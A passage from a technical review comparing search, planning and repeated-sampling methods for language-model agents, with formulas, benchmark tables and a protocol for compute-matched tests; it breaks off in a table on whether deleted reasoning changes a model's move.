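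When the candidates are alike, the method keeps fewer of them, choosing those the evaluator scores highest, and extends each with fewer new steps. Measuring similarity takes almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the model already computed while writing the step.

Huang and colleagues support this with a calculation of how many samples are enough to estimate how uncertain the final answer will still be after the next step:

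n ≥ [ 2 · min(L²U, R²/4) / ε² + 2R / (3ε) ] × ln(2/δ)

U measures how much the candidates differ, and R is the greatest possible uncertainty about the answer. L limits how quickly that uncertainty can change as the wording of a step changes. The estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. If R = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, then 32 samples are enough when the candidates differ widely, and 8 when they are identical.

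The assumption behind L is that steps with similar text leave similar uncertainty about the answer. This often fails in planning, where "take the 22:30 bus" and "take the 23:30 bus" are nearly the same sentence but can leave different uncertainty. Huang and colleagues treat the formula as a guideline. Agreement among candidates also doesn't mean a step is right. If the model makes the same mistake in all eight, the method saves the computation of repeating it but doesn't help find the correct step.

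Across two models, two evaluators and three sets of mathematics problems, the method cut token use by 10% to 42% for beam search (median 23%) and by 31% to 90% for Monte Carlo tree search (median 41%). The 90% reduction came from one setting on MATH-500, where standard Monte Carlo tree search used 134,000 tokens per problem, about twice as many as on the much harder AIME competition problems. In that MATH-500 setting, the search also took one-ninth of the time, and accuracy went from 88% to 89%. In the other settings, accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +6.7 points. The largest changes were on AIME, where each of the 30 problems counts for 3.3 points.

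These savings overlap with the others in this section and with those from FLARE's action pruning, which cut its token use by about two thirds at similar accuracy. Two methods that each save half of the tokens may both remove the same near-duplicates, so a designer can't assume that their savings multiply.

### Planning only at some steps

An agent can also plan too much without building a tree. ReAct-style agents usually reason before every action, even though the last plan may still be good. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should write a new plan.

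They describe the decision as a comparison of benefit and cost. The benefit is the improvement in expected reward from replacing the current plan with a new one. The cost is

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first two terms are tokens and waiting time. The third is the harm from changing plans too often, which is greatest when the plans are poor. An agent that switches between two reasonable routes at every step may make less progress than one that sticks to either route.

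The researchers first used Llama-3.3-70B without extra training and made it plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. One environment was a graph that the agent could only partly see. The other was Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. In both, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. Planning at every step took more computation and gave worse results. In the graph, the agent that always planned also revisited old locations most often, which fits the idea that constant replanning makes an agent waver.

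Telling the model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding it for progress in the game and penalizing it for the tokens in each plan. Without the first stage, a model that learned to plan by reinforcement learning did worse than one that learned only to act.

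The trained 8B agent scored 0.387 in Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and generated 85% fewer tokens. Only the 8B model had been trained on the game, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from better timing of planning. The planning agent also beat an 8B model trained in the same two stages without plans, which is a fairer comparison. When the penalty for planning was raised, the agent planned less and performed almost as well, perhaps because it had learned to choose good actions without writing out its reasons.

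The environments in these experiments pause while the agent thinks, so a slow search had no penalty. In the booking example, however, flight B may sell out during a ten-minute search.

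## Comparing search with repeated sampling at equal cost

Most reported gains from search are relative to a single greedy run. Wei and colleagues note that papers on Monte Carlo tree search routinely report improvements of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming. But the search used far more computation, which the greedy agent could have used to try each task several more times. Showing that search itself helped requires comparing it with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

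### What extra attempts achieve on their own

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 94% chance in eight. A search that uses eight times as much computation as a single run and solves 60% of tasks doubles the success rate, but may still be a worse use of that computation than eight separate attempts.

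Repeated sampling rarely does as well as the formula predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the 30% is an average over tasks, half of which the agent solves 60% of the time and half of which it never solves. Five attempts would then solve 49% of tasks instead of 83%. *Tree of Thoughts* shows how large this effect can be. A single chain of thought solved 4% of the Game of 24 puzzles, so the formula predicts that 100 chains would include a correct answer for 98% of puzzles, but they did so for only 49%.

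Repeated sampling also needs a way to pick the right attempt. Cinquin and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of their maths problems, and at least one was correct for 79.8% of the problems. Their evaluator picked a correct solution for 72.7% of the problems, and a majority vote did so for 71.4%. Imperfect selection may be why re-ranking levelled off after about seven attempts in Koh and colleagues' web experiment.

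An exact checker removes this loss and lets the agent stop at the first success, so it needs fewer attempts. With p = 30% and a limit of five attempts, the agent would make 2.8 attempts on average.

### When search should win

Suppose a task has two stages, such as finding a bug and then fixing it, and each stage succeeds one time in ten. A full attempt then succeeds one time in a hundred, so repeated sampling takes an average of 100 independent attempts, or 200 stage runs, to succeed once.

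Suppose the agent can check the result of the first stage and save it if it is good. It then needs ten runs on average for each stage, or 20 in total.

The check and the saved state each account for half of the reduction in runs. With a check but no way to save the state, the agent could skip the second stage whenever the first had failed, but it would still need 100 runs of the first stage and ten of the second, or 110 in total. Being able to return to a good first-stage result avoids the other 90 runs.

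For a task with m stages that each succeed with probability p, independent attempts at the whole task take m/pᵐ stage runs on average, while an agent that checks and saves each stage takes m/p. With three stages and p = 10%, checking and saving each stage reduces the average from 3,000 runs to 30. Search saves little when each stage is reliable. With two stages and p = 90%, the average falls only from 2.5 runs to 2.2.

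Search's advantage depends on how accurate the halfway check is. The table covers a check that makes mistakes at the same rate on good and bad results. The agent keeps the first result that the check accepts, tries the second stage a limited number of times, and starts again if every try fails. Each row uses the limit that gives the lowest total. We assume the agent can always recognise a finished success.

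| Halfway check | Average stage runs per success |
| --- | --- |
| Always right | 20 |
| Right 90% of the time | 42 |
| Right 80% of the time | 63 |
| No check | 144 |
| Independent full attempts | 200 |

A check that is right 90% of the time doubles the work, because only one first-stage result in ten is good and so half of the results it accepts are bad. Without a check, the tenfold advantage disappears, leaving only a small saving from running the first stage once for every four tries at the second. An agent that never restarts would do much worse, because it would be stuck with a bad first stage 90% of the time.

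These figures leave out the compute used for checking. With a perfect check, the agent checks ten first-stage results on average, so each check could use as much compute as 18 stage runs before search lost its advantage. The figures also assume an exact check at the end. If the same imperfect evaluator also chooses the final answer, search can do worse than sampling, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment with a corrupted oracle.

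### Simple retries against elaborate agents

In 2024, two papers changed what counts as a convincing comparison. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, re-ran several published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and recorded what each one cost. They also tested three baselines that use the example tests in the problem description as a check:

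- *Retry* calls the same model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the tests.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way, so that later attempts vary more.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table gives averages over five runs. All the agents use GPT-4 from the start except escalation, which uses it only after three cheaper models have failed. Reflexion writes critiques of its own failed programs, and LDB is a debugging agent.

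| Agent | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Language Agent Tree Search | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Tree search cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Its accuracy ranged from 82.3% to 91.5% over the five runs, so it may be no worse than a single call, but it cost about 70 times as much. Results were similar with an older version of GPT-4, where tree search solved 83.5% of problems for $360 and warming solved 90.6% for $3.88. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval.

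The two-stage calculation predicts this result for such problems. GPT-4 wrote a correct program nine times in ten, so search could improve little, and running the example tests already exposed most failures quickly when retrying. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the value of planning, reflection and debugging in code generation is an open question, and that they may still help on harder programming tasks.

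### Search helps on problems of medium difficulty

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares beam search with re-ranking, which it calls best-of-N, to find when search does better. The experiments used a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition-style maths problems, with a trained evaluator that scored each step and budgets of up to 256 answers. The paper's version of best-of-N adds up the scores of all the samples that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

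Beam search clearly beat re-ranking at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. The researchers also tested a beam search that looked k steps ahead before scoring each step, which they counted as using k + 1 times as much of the budget. It generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

Results varied widely with problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. The researchers sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in a single attempt. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget increased. In the next two, it consistently beat re-ranking, and in the hardest group, no method made much progress.

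On easy problems, most samples are already good, and a stronger search mainly finds answers that the evaluator overrates. Some of these overrated answers contained repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, complete samples are rarely correct, so it helps to keep a good partial solution and build on it. If the model almost never produces a correct step, there are almost no correct solutions for either method to select.

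Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched re-ranking while using only a quarter of its budget, for example 16 answers instead of 64. But Snell and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 samples, eight times their largest search budget, and didn't count those samples. Their budget also excludes the computation used to evaluate answers.

Later studies mostly agree that no method is best everywhere. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best choice depends on the model that proposes the steps, the evaluator and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems and found that no strategy was best throughout. Cinquin and colleagues' tree searches generated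 considerably more tokens than re-ranking but didn't significantly beat it.

### A comparison with fixed token budgets

Miyamoto and colleagues give a more direct comparison in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*. Every method could generate 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem. The researchers' own method, budget-guided Monte Carlo tree search, explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing answers as its tokens run out. At each point in the tree, it follows the branch with the highest value of

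V + ρ · c · P · √( ln m₀ / m )

- V is the average adjusted score of the states in the branch.
- ρ is the share of the token budget that is left, so it falls from 1 to 0 during the search.
- c is the exploration constant, as in the UCT formula.
- P is a weight that favours branches whose first state scored well.
- m is the number of states in the branch, and m₀ is the number in the whole subtree that contains it.

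The second term rewards exploration, and multiplying it by ρ shrinks that reward as the search uses up its budget. The adjustment to V also favours depth by giving each unfinished state a bonus of (1 − ρ) × d / D, where d is the state's depth and D is the depth at which answers usually appear. If answers usually appear at depth 8 and half the budget is left, a state at depth 6 gets 0.375 and one at depth 2 gets 0.125. With a tenth of the budget left, the bonuses are 0.675 and 0.225.

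The search chooses between adding a new branch and following an existing one. The score for adding a branch is the average of the existing branches' scores plus ρ times the variance of those scores, so the search is most likely to branch early, when the scores are spread out.

The researchers tested three open models on the hardest level of MATH-500 and on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They turned off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B because it would have used too much of the budget. A separate 7B model, GenPRM, scored the steps. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three budgets, with three trials at each.

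| Problems and model | One answer | Repeated sampling | Standard tree search | Budget-guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3 32B | 73.1% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| AIME, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| AIME, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
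| AIME, Qwen3 32B | 26.7% | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Budget-guided search raised Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points over a single answer. Repeated sampling with the same number of tokens raised it by 20, so searching added less than one point. With Qwen3, repeated sampling accounts for about half of the gain from search.

Repeated sampling also beat standard Monte Carlo tree search, on average, in five of the six rows. The new method beat repeated sampling in 14 of 18 combinations of model, problem set and budget, tied in three and lost in one, when Llama had 30,000 tokens on MATH-500 (44.3% against 45.0%). Its average lead ranged from 0.7 to 3.9 points. On AIME, where one problem is worth 1.7 points, the largest lead amounts to about two problems.

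The other baselines mostly did worse than repeated sampling. Having the model revise one answer repeatedly gave about the same accuracy as a single answer. LiteSearch, a tree search that stops early to save tokens, scored below repeated sampling on average with every model and on both problem sets. In one run with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, a beam search that kept five states and tried ten continuations of each scored 32.8%, 53.7% and 59.7% at the three token budgets, while repeated sampling scored 63.2%, 66.4% and 70.2%. At 10,000 tokens the beam search did worse than a single answer, probably because it often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

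The token budget covers only the output of the model that proposes the steps. It excludes prompt tokens and all tokens used by GenPRM, which writes an analysis of every step before scoring it. This may matter less here than in other studies, because GenPRM also scored every step of the answers from repeated sampling. But repeated sampling can use a majority vote instead, which needs no evaluator calls, so if all tokens were counted, it could have drawn many more samples within the same budget.

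Comparing methods by the number of answers they finish can be misleading. With Llama and 30,000 tokens on AIME, budget-guided search produced 414 correct answers per trial, compared with 48 for repeated sampling. But accuracy was only 10.6% with search and 5.6% with repeated sampling, because most of the search's correct answers were to the same few problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* warns that two methods can also finish the same number of answers with very different amounts of computation.

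### The same search with an answer key

Miyamoto and colleagues also tested 120 university physics questions, where standard tree search beat repeated sampling by 23.7% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5 and by 32.6% to 24.0% with Qwen3. The evaluator probably explains the difference. No trained evaluator for partial physics solutions was available, so the researchers completed each partial solution five times and scored it by the share of completions that matched the correct answer.

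Agents in real use have no answer key, so these gains show what search could do with a much better halfway check than most tasks offer. The comparison also favours search in two other ways. First, a majority vote chose the final answer, so repeated sampling did not benefit from the key, which could have identified any correct sample. Second, the paper's rule counts only tokens that create new states, which leaves out the five extra completions.

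### A comparison with a fixed number of evaluations

*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) sets the budget in evaluations or rounds instead of tokens. This suits tasks where testing a candidate takes a lot of resources. In its search, ExTS, each state is a complete candidate, such as a program, and each branch is a revision of it.

ExTS changes standard Monte Carlo tree search in three ways. It stretches the differences between high scores, so that with the default settings a candidate halfway between the worst and best scores counts as 0.16 instead of 0.5. It considers making a new revision of a candidate alongside the existing revisions, and estimates the new one's value from results already found below that candidate. And once a candidate has been revised, it can be revised again only if it scores above the bottom quarter.

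The researchers tested ExTS on writing better prompts for a question-answering program (HotpotQA) and a fact-checking program (HoVeR), solving coding problems, identifying molecules from their spectra, and designing *workflows*, which are programs that combine several model calls. Each result is an average over three runs.

| Task | Without a tree | Earlier search method | ExTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
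| Prompts, HotpotQA | 41.4% (original prompt) | 58.6% (GEPA) | 64.9% |
| Prompts, HoVeR | 36.1% (original prompt) | 50.3% (GEPA) | 50.5% |
| Code, LiveCodeBench | Not listed | 45.6% (standard tree search) | 46.2% |
| Molecules, K-MSE | 79.8% (chain of thought) | 89.8% (MCTSr) | 91.0% |
| Workflows, DROP | 89.3 (one chain of revisions) | 87.9 (AFlow) | 91.0 |

DROP scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, out of 100. The gain on HotpotQA is substantial, but the gain on HoVeR is within the noise. On LiveCodeBench, where each method could try 128 programs per problem, the lead over standard tree search is about one problem out of 182. The paper also reports an 11.7% relative gain over another tree search, AB-MCTS, on the 82 hard problems. This is a rise from 17.1% to 19.1%, or fewer than two problems.

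These experiments show that ExTS is a good way to search, but not that search was necessary, because none of them includes repeated sampling with the same budget. That comparison would have been easy to run on LiveCodeBench. An agent could write 128 independent programs and submit one that passes the public tests, which ExTS used as its evaluator.

The closest comparison is on DROP, where the simplest method revised one workflow 20 times without branching. It beat AFlow, a method that chooses which earlier workflow to revise. ExTS scored 1.7 points higher than the simplest method, but scores varied by one to two points between runs.

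Equal numbers of rounds also don't mean equal costs. On DROP, each method had 20 rounds, but the chain cost $36.70, AFlow $26.09 and ExTS $15.26, because the prompt grows with the chain of earlier revisions. Comparing dollars instead of rounds would therefore strengthen the case for ExTS on this task. Fang and Wang report dollar costs only for DROP. Each evaluation counts as one towards their budgets, even when it involves running a single workflow on 200 problems five times.

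A version of ExTS with settings adjusted for each task using pilot runs did even better, reaching 47.4% on LiveCodeBench. Fang and Wang acknowledge that a pilot on a new task would leave less of the budget for the final search.

### A protocol for a fair test

A designer can test whether search is worth the extra compute by comparing it with repeated sampling on the tasks the agent will do.

1. **Use the same agent in both arms.** Give both methods the same model, prompt, tools and rules for rejecting invalid actions. In Dihan and colleagues' web experiments, better action handling alone accounted for more than half of the improvement.

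2. **Count every call.** Add up prompt and output tokens for proposing, scoring and rollouts, including any tokens a reasoning model uses to backtrack within its own chain. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) adds the tokens used for scoring to those used for generating candidates, and Li records input tokens, output tokens, model calls and running time. Tool fees and environment resets belong in the total too. Report one-off costs, such as pilot runs and training an evaluator, separately, because their share of the cost falls as the agent does more tasks.

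3. **Give the retry baseline the same checks.** If the search can run tests, the retry agent should run them too and stop at the first program that passes. Without an exact checker, let the search's own evaluator re-rank the attempts, and also try a majority vote if the answers are short enough to compare. Use a temperature high enough for the attempts to differ. Record how often at least one attempt succeeds as well as how often the method picks a successful one, since a large gap between the two means that selection is the problem.

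4. **Test several budgets.** Four budgets, each double the last, will usually show whether one method overtakes the other. *SETS* (2025) describes how to draw the curves. At each budget, try several settings for each method and plot the best result. Choose the settings on separate tasks, because a method with more settings to try is more likely to look good by luck.

5. **Report results by difficulty.** Run the greedy agent about ten times on each task and group the tasks by how often it succeeds. These runs should be separate from the ones in the comparison. Otherwise, a task on which the baseline was unlucky will end up in the "hard" group, and search will seem to help there.

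6. **Repeat the whole comparison with different random seeds.** This is expensive for agents, since *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through a set of software benchmarks at a few hundred dollars. But one pass can easily mislead. Suppose search solves 20 tasks that retries miss, and retries solve 10 that search misses, out of 200. Search is ahead by five points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the lead could still be chance. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but only more tasks can show whether the result holds beyond the ones in the test.

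## Letting the model backtrack in its own reasoning

Tree search and repeated sampling need a program outside the model to store states, start attempts or compare scores. A reasoning model can do part of this work in one long output. If its prompt includes the fares and the bus timetable, it might write that flight A lands at 23:30, work out that the taxi brings the total to €410, reject A and move on to B. The model has then tried a branch, judged it and backtracked before the agent acts. This is still a single pass because the program that runs the agent makes one call and gets one plan.

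### How it differs from tree search

A search program stores each state separately, so when it returns to an earlier state, it can send the model only the steps that led there. When the model backtracks within a single output, the rejected work stays in the context. The abandoned sums for flight A remain alongside the current ones for flight B, and the model has to work out from the text which numbers still apply and which options it has already tried.

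The computation also grows differently. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so a long output takes more work per token than a short one. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the operations needed to generate T tokens as

L × [ A × T + d × T(T + 1)/2 ]

- L is the number of layers in the model.
- A is the work per token in each layer that doesn't depend on the length of the text.
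- d is the width of the model's internal representation.

For their model with 17 million parameters, L is 8, d is 512 and A is about 2.2 million. Generating 4,096 tokens as one output takes 39% more operations than generating them as eight outputs of 512 tokens. A grows roughly with the square of d, so in a large model the second term matters only for much longer outputs. A search program keeps each context shorter, but the model may have to process the shared text again on every call unless the server caches it.

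The designer of a search program can set the number of branches, make the search try flight C, or run an exact checker on every state. With a reasoning model, the designer can cap the tokens or ask for more effort, but the model determines what to try and when to stop. Many commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning, so the designer may not see which options the model rejected.

The model also gets no feedback from the environment until its output ends and the agent acts, so its backtracking, like any search over text, can use only the information the model already has. An agent that reasons before every action does get observations between actions, but it may already have done something it can't undo, such as buying a ticket.

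### Learning from search traces or from solutions

Qin and colleagues tested whether backtracking in text is a good use of computation. They trained small models from scratch on CountDown, a puzzle like Game of 24 but with a varying target, and on hard Sudoku, in which only about 20 of the 81 cells are filled at the start. The models had 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku. A depth-first search program produced the training data for both puzzles. The *backtracking model* learned from the full record of each search, including the wrong turns, while the *direct model* learned only from the successful path in each record.

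On each of 200 new CountDown puzzles and 200 new Sudoku puzzles, the backtracking model wrote one output of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model made several independent attempts. Both kinds of puzzle have an exact checker, so a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, the direct model did better on CountDown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

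The researchers found two reasons for the loss on CountDown. The first is that the backtracking model copied the mediocre search program that produced its training data. That program solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model tended to take many wrong turns on the same puzzles as the program. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped the backtracking model, but not enough to overtake the direct one.

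The second reason is that the model wrote out steps it could have done without writing them down. When the researchers left the last step of each search out of the training data, the backtracking model solved 124 of 200 puzzles at the largest budget, up from 102 and about level with the direct model.

Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite result on Sudoku to the depth of the search. CountDown takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells left to fill. To test this, they joined two CountDown puzzles so that the model had to reach an intermediate target first. The direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. Starting the Sudoku puzzles with ten more cells filled in reduced the 38-million-parameter backtracking model's lead, although the results for a smaller model were unclear. These results fit the earlier calculation for tasks with several unreliable stages.

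Depth may not be the whole explanation, because the two puzzles also differed in the quality of their training data. The Sudoku program used seven human solving techniques and solved 98% of its puzzles, so a model trained to imitate it had much better examples to learn from.

Reinforcement learning changed the results on CountDown, the only puzzle on which the researchers tried it. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After this training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the puzzles at the largest budget, more than the program it had learned from. Its wrong turns also matched the program's less closely than before, which suggests that it had found other ways to search.

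Reinforcement learning also improved the direct model, which then solved a little over 40% of puzzles in a single attempt. But its attempts became so similar that making more of them solved few additional puzzles. Before this training, the model could already solve the same puzzles within 64 attempts, so the training mainly helped it solve them more reliably.

These experiments show that training on a record of a search isn't necessarily better than training on a solution, but they can't show whether a large reasoning model should backtrack. The CountDown models had a vocabulary of 74 tokens and trained only on that puzzle. They first learned to search by copying a program, while large reasoning models start with broad knowledge and usually strengthen their backtracking through reinforcement learning. The small model also needed reinforcement learning to outperform the program it had copied.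 Size mattered even within the small range tested, from 3 million to 144 million parameters. On CountDown, the direct model improved as it grew, but the backtracking model didn't because its performance was already close to the limit set by its training data. On Sudoku, both models improved with size.

### A separate context for each branch

A model can learn to search without keeping every failed branch in its context. In *TSLM* (tree-structured language modeling), Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on whole search trees, including dead ends. At each state, the model lists several next steps and marks each one as open, failed or solved. A program that only keeps records then copies each open branch into a separate context, which contains the path to that branch and the alternatives listed before it at each level, but nothing from unrelated branches.

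The researchers compared this with a model that learned to write the entire search as one text. They also tested a model trained only on solutions, both alone and inside a Tree of Thoughts search.

| Task | Solutions only | Search in one text | Separate contexts | *Tree of Thoughts* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Grid navigation, sizes seen in training | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% | 95.0% |
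| Grid navigation, larger grids | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% | 42.7% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% | 62.3% |

In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the first 100 finished paths is correct, which favours *Tree of Thoughts* because the other columns count only one answer.

On Game of 24, separating the branches more than doubled the success rate of a model that had already learned to search. Irrelevant text probably caused errors when the model kept its whole search in a single text, but some of those searches may also have grown too long to finish. On GSM8K, where most steps have an obvious continuation, the gain was much smaller.

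The model with separate contexts also correctly identified 97 of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles, because it ran out of open branches and stopped. The other trained models almost always gave an invalid answer. An agent that runs out of branches could likewise report that no booking fits the budget, but only if it had listed every reasonable option.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can learn systematic search without reinforcement learning, but their comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse in general. Their GRPO model solved 15% of the Game of 24 puzzles, fewer than the model that had simply copied solutions, so that training run apparently taught it very little about the puzzle. In Qin and colleagues' CountDown experiment, GRPO produced a large gain.

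### Letting the model choose when to switch branches

In another design, an outside program keeps track of the tree, but the model decides when to leave a branch. In *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025), the model scores every legal action in the current state. The agent takes the best one, and the program puts the others in a queue ordered by score. Before each later step, the model decides whether the current path still looks promising. If it doesn't, the program takes the highest-scoring action from the queue, wherever it is in the tree.

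Monte Carlo tree search instead uses a fixed exploration constant, and a poor choice can sharply reduce its success rate. With GPT-4o, it solved 100% of small Sudokus when the constant was 0.5 and 2.2% when it was 1. The table compares the better setting with LLM-First Search, using GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

| Puzzle | Monte Carlo, GPT-4o | LLM-First, GPT-4o | Monte Carlo, o3-mini | LLM-First, o3-mini |
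| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 5 numbers | 60.0% | 63.2% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Countdown, 7 numbers | 32.6% | 47.4% | 41.1% | 78.9% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 100% | 96.8% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| Sudoku, 6 × 6 | 0% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 25.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 18 or 19 puzzles of each kind and five runs per puzzle, so differences of a few points mean little. The large gains are with o3-mini on the two harder kinds of puzzle, which suggests that a stronger model switches at better times.

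Herr and colleagues compare their method only with other search programs. They don't test how well a reasoning model such as o3-mini does when it tries to solve the whole puzzle in one output, so their results don't show that the queue is worth having.

### Searching during training

A developer can also use search only during training, so that the agent runs without it. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists Monte Carlo tree search among the team's unsuccessful attempts. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the team limited how far each node could branch, and the model then tended to settle on answers that were only locally good. The team also found it hard to train an accurate evaluator for partial answers. R1 instead learned its long reasoning through reinforcement learning on complete answers.

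Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler tree that needs no evaluator for partial work. For each question, the agent first makes M complete attempts in parallel. The program then picks N random steps in each attempt, and the agent continues from each of them to a new ending. After L rounds of this, there are M × (LN + 1) attempts. If a full attempt costs B and a random step lies halfway through on average, the total cost is

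M × B × (1 + LN/2)

The paper's formula leaves M out of the last term, but the paper's budgets fit the version given here, which includes it. With M = 2, N = 2 and L = 1, the agent gets six attempts for the same compute as four.

The tree also gives more precise feedback. When an independent attempt fails, every step in it gets the same blame. If two attempts share their first three steps and only one succeeds, the difference must come from a later step. The researchers therefore score each attempt against others in the same tree and against all attempts at the question. Training collapsed when they used only the comparison within a tree and each tree had few branches.

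They trained agents to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches. The table shows each method's share of exact answers, averaged over four question sets. Both methods had a budget of about four full attempts per question.

| Model | Trained on independent attempts | Trained on trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 36.8% |
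| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41.8% | 45.3% |

With Qwen2.5 3B, independent attempts reached 33.9% even with four times the budget. The gains were smaller on questions that needed only one lookup, where a tree has almost no places to branch. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard web questions, the 14B model's score rose only from 2.4 to 2.6 out of 100. Ji and colleagues attribute this small gain to a lack of equally hard training questions.

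Like the trained ALFWorld policy, the finished agent acts without a tree, so the developer runs the search only during training instead of on every task.

### Whether the written search decides the action

A model that writes out several options and their consequences may still choose by some other method. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose it because models have probably seen far less of it in training than of chess or Go.

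They ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models, counting a model twice if it played at two levels of reasoning effort. They could analyse only the 14 that return their complete reasoning, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-OSS. The other 13, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return at most a summary, which omits intermediate steps. The findings therefore leave out many of the strongest players, and a few of the 14 models analysed aren't trained for long reasoning.

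The 14 models produced 9,696 reasoning traces. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the player had considered, with the player's own options at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. In a check against 140 trees drawn by a person, GPT-5 got the maximum depth right 98.6% of the time and the entire tree right 75% of the time. Most of the mismatched trees were only slightly different.

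Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high effort than at medium effort. But the average maximum depth was only 1.78 moves, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people search 4 to 6 moves deep in the same game, but it inferred depth from the moves they chose, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, but depth did not once the researchers controlled for that number. The study covered 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so a modest effect of depth could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result resembles Koh and colleagues' web experiment, in which trying five actions and looking one step ahead produced most of the gain from search.

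Chen and colleagues tested whether the deeper parts of each tree helped explain the move. Suppose move X leaves a position that scores 5, but the trace also mentions a reply that would lower the score to −10. Move Y leaves a position that scores 3, and the opponent's best reply lowers it to 2. A player who uses the deeper positions chooses Y, while one who ignores them chooses X. The researchers fitted both kinds of player to 13 of the models, leaving out one with too few usable traces. The player who ignored the deeper positions fitted every model better. On turns where the two predictions differed and one was right, this player was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

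A different way of scoring positions weakens the finding slightly. The researchers repeated the test with a more general set of board patterns and let the weight on deeper positions vary between 0 and 1. The resulting weight was zero for ten models, but 0.21 and 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

A model that ignores deeper positions can still account for what the opponent will do. The scoring counts the opponent's unfinished lines, so a position in which the opponent already has three in a row can get a low score without any lookahead. Models that gave more weight to these threats won more often.

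To test whether parts of the reasoning affected the final choice, the researchers deleted them and had each of three models choose again. The ranges in the table span the three models.

| Text deleted from the reasoning | How often the move changed |
| --- | --- |
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
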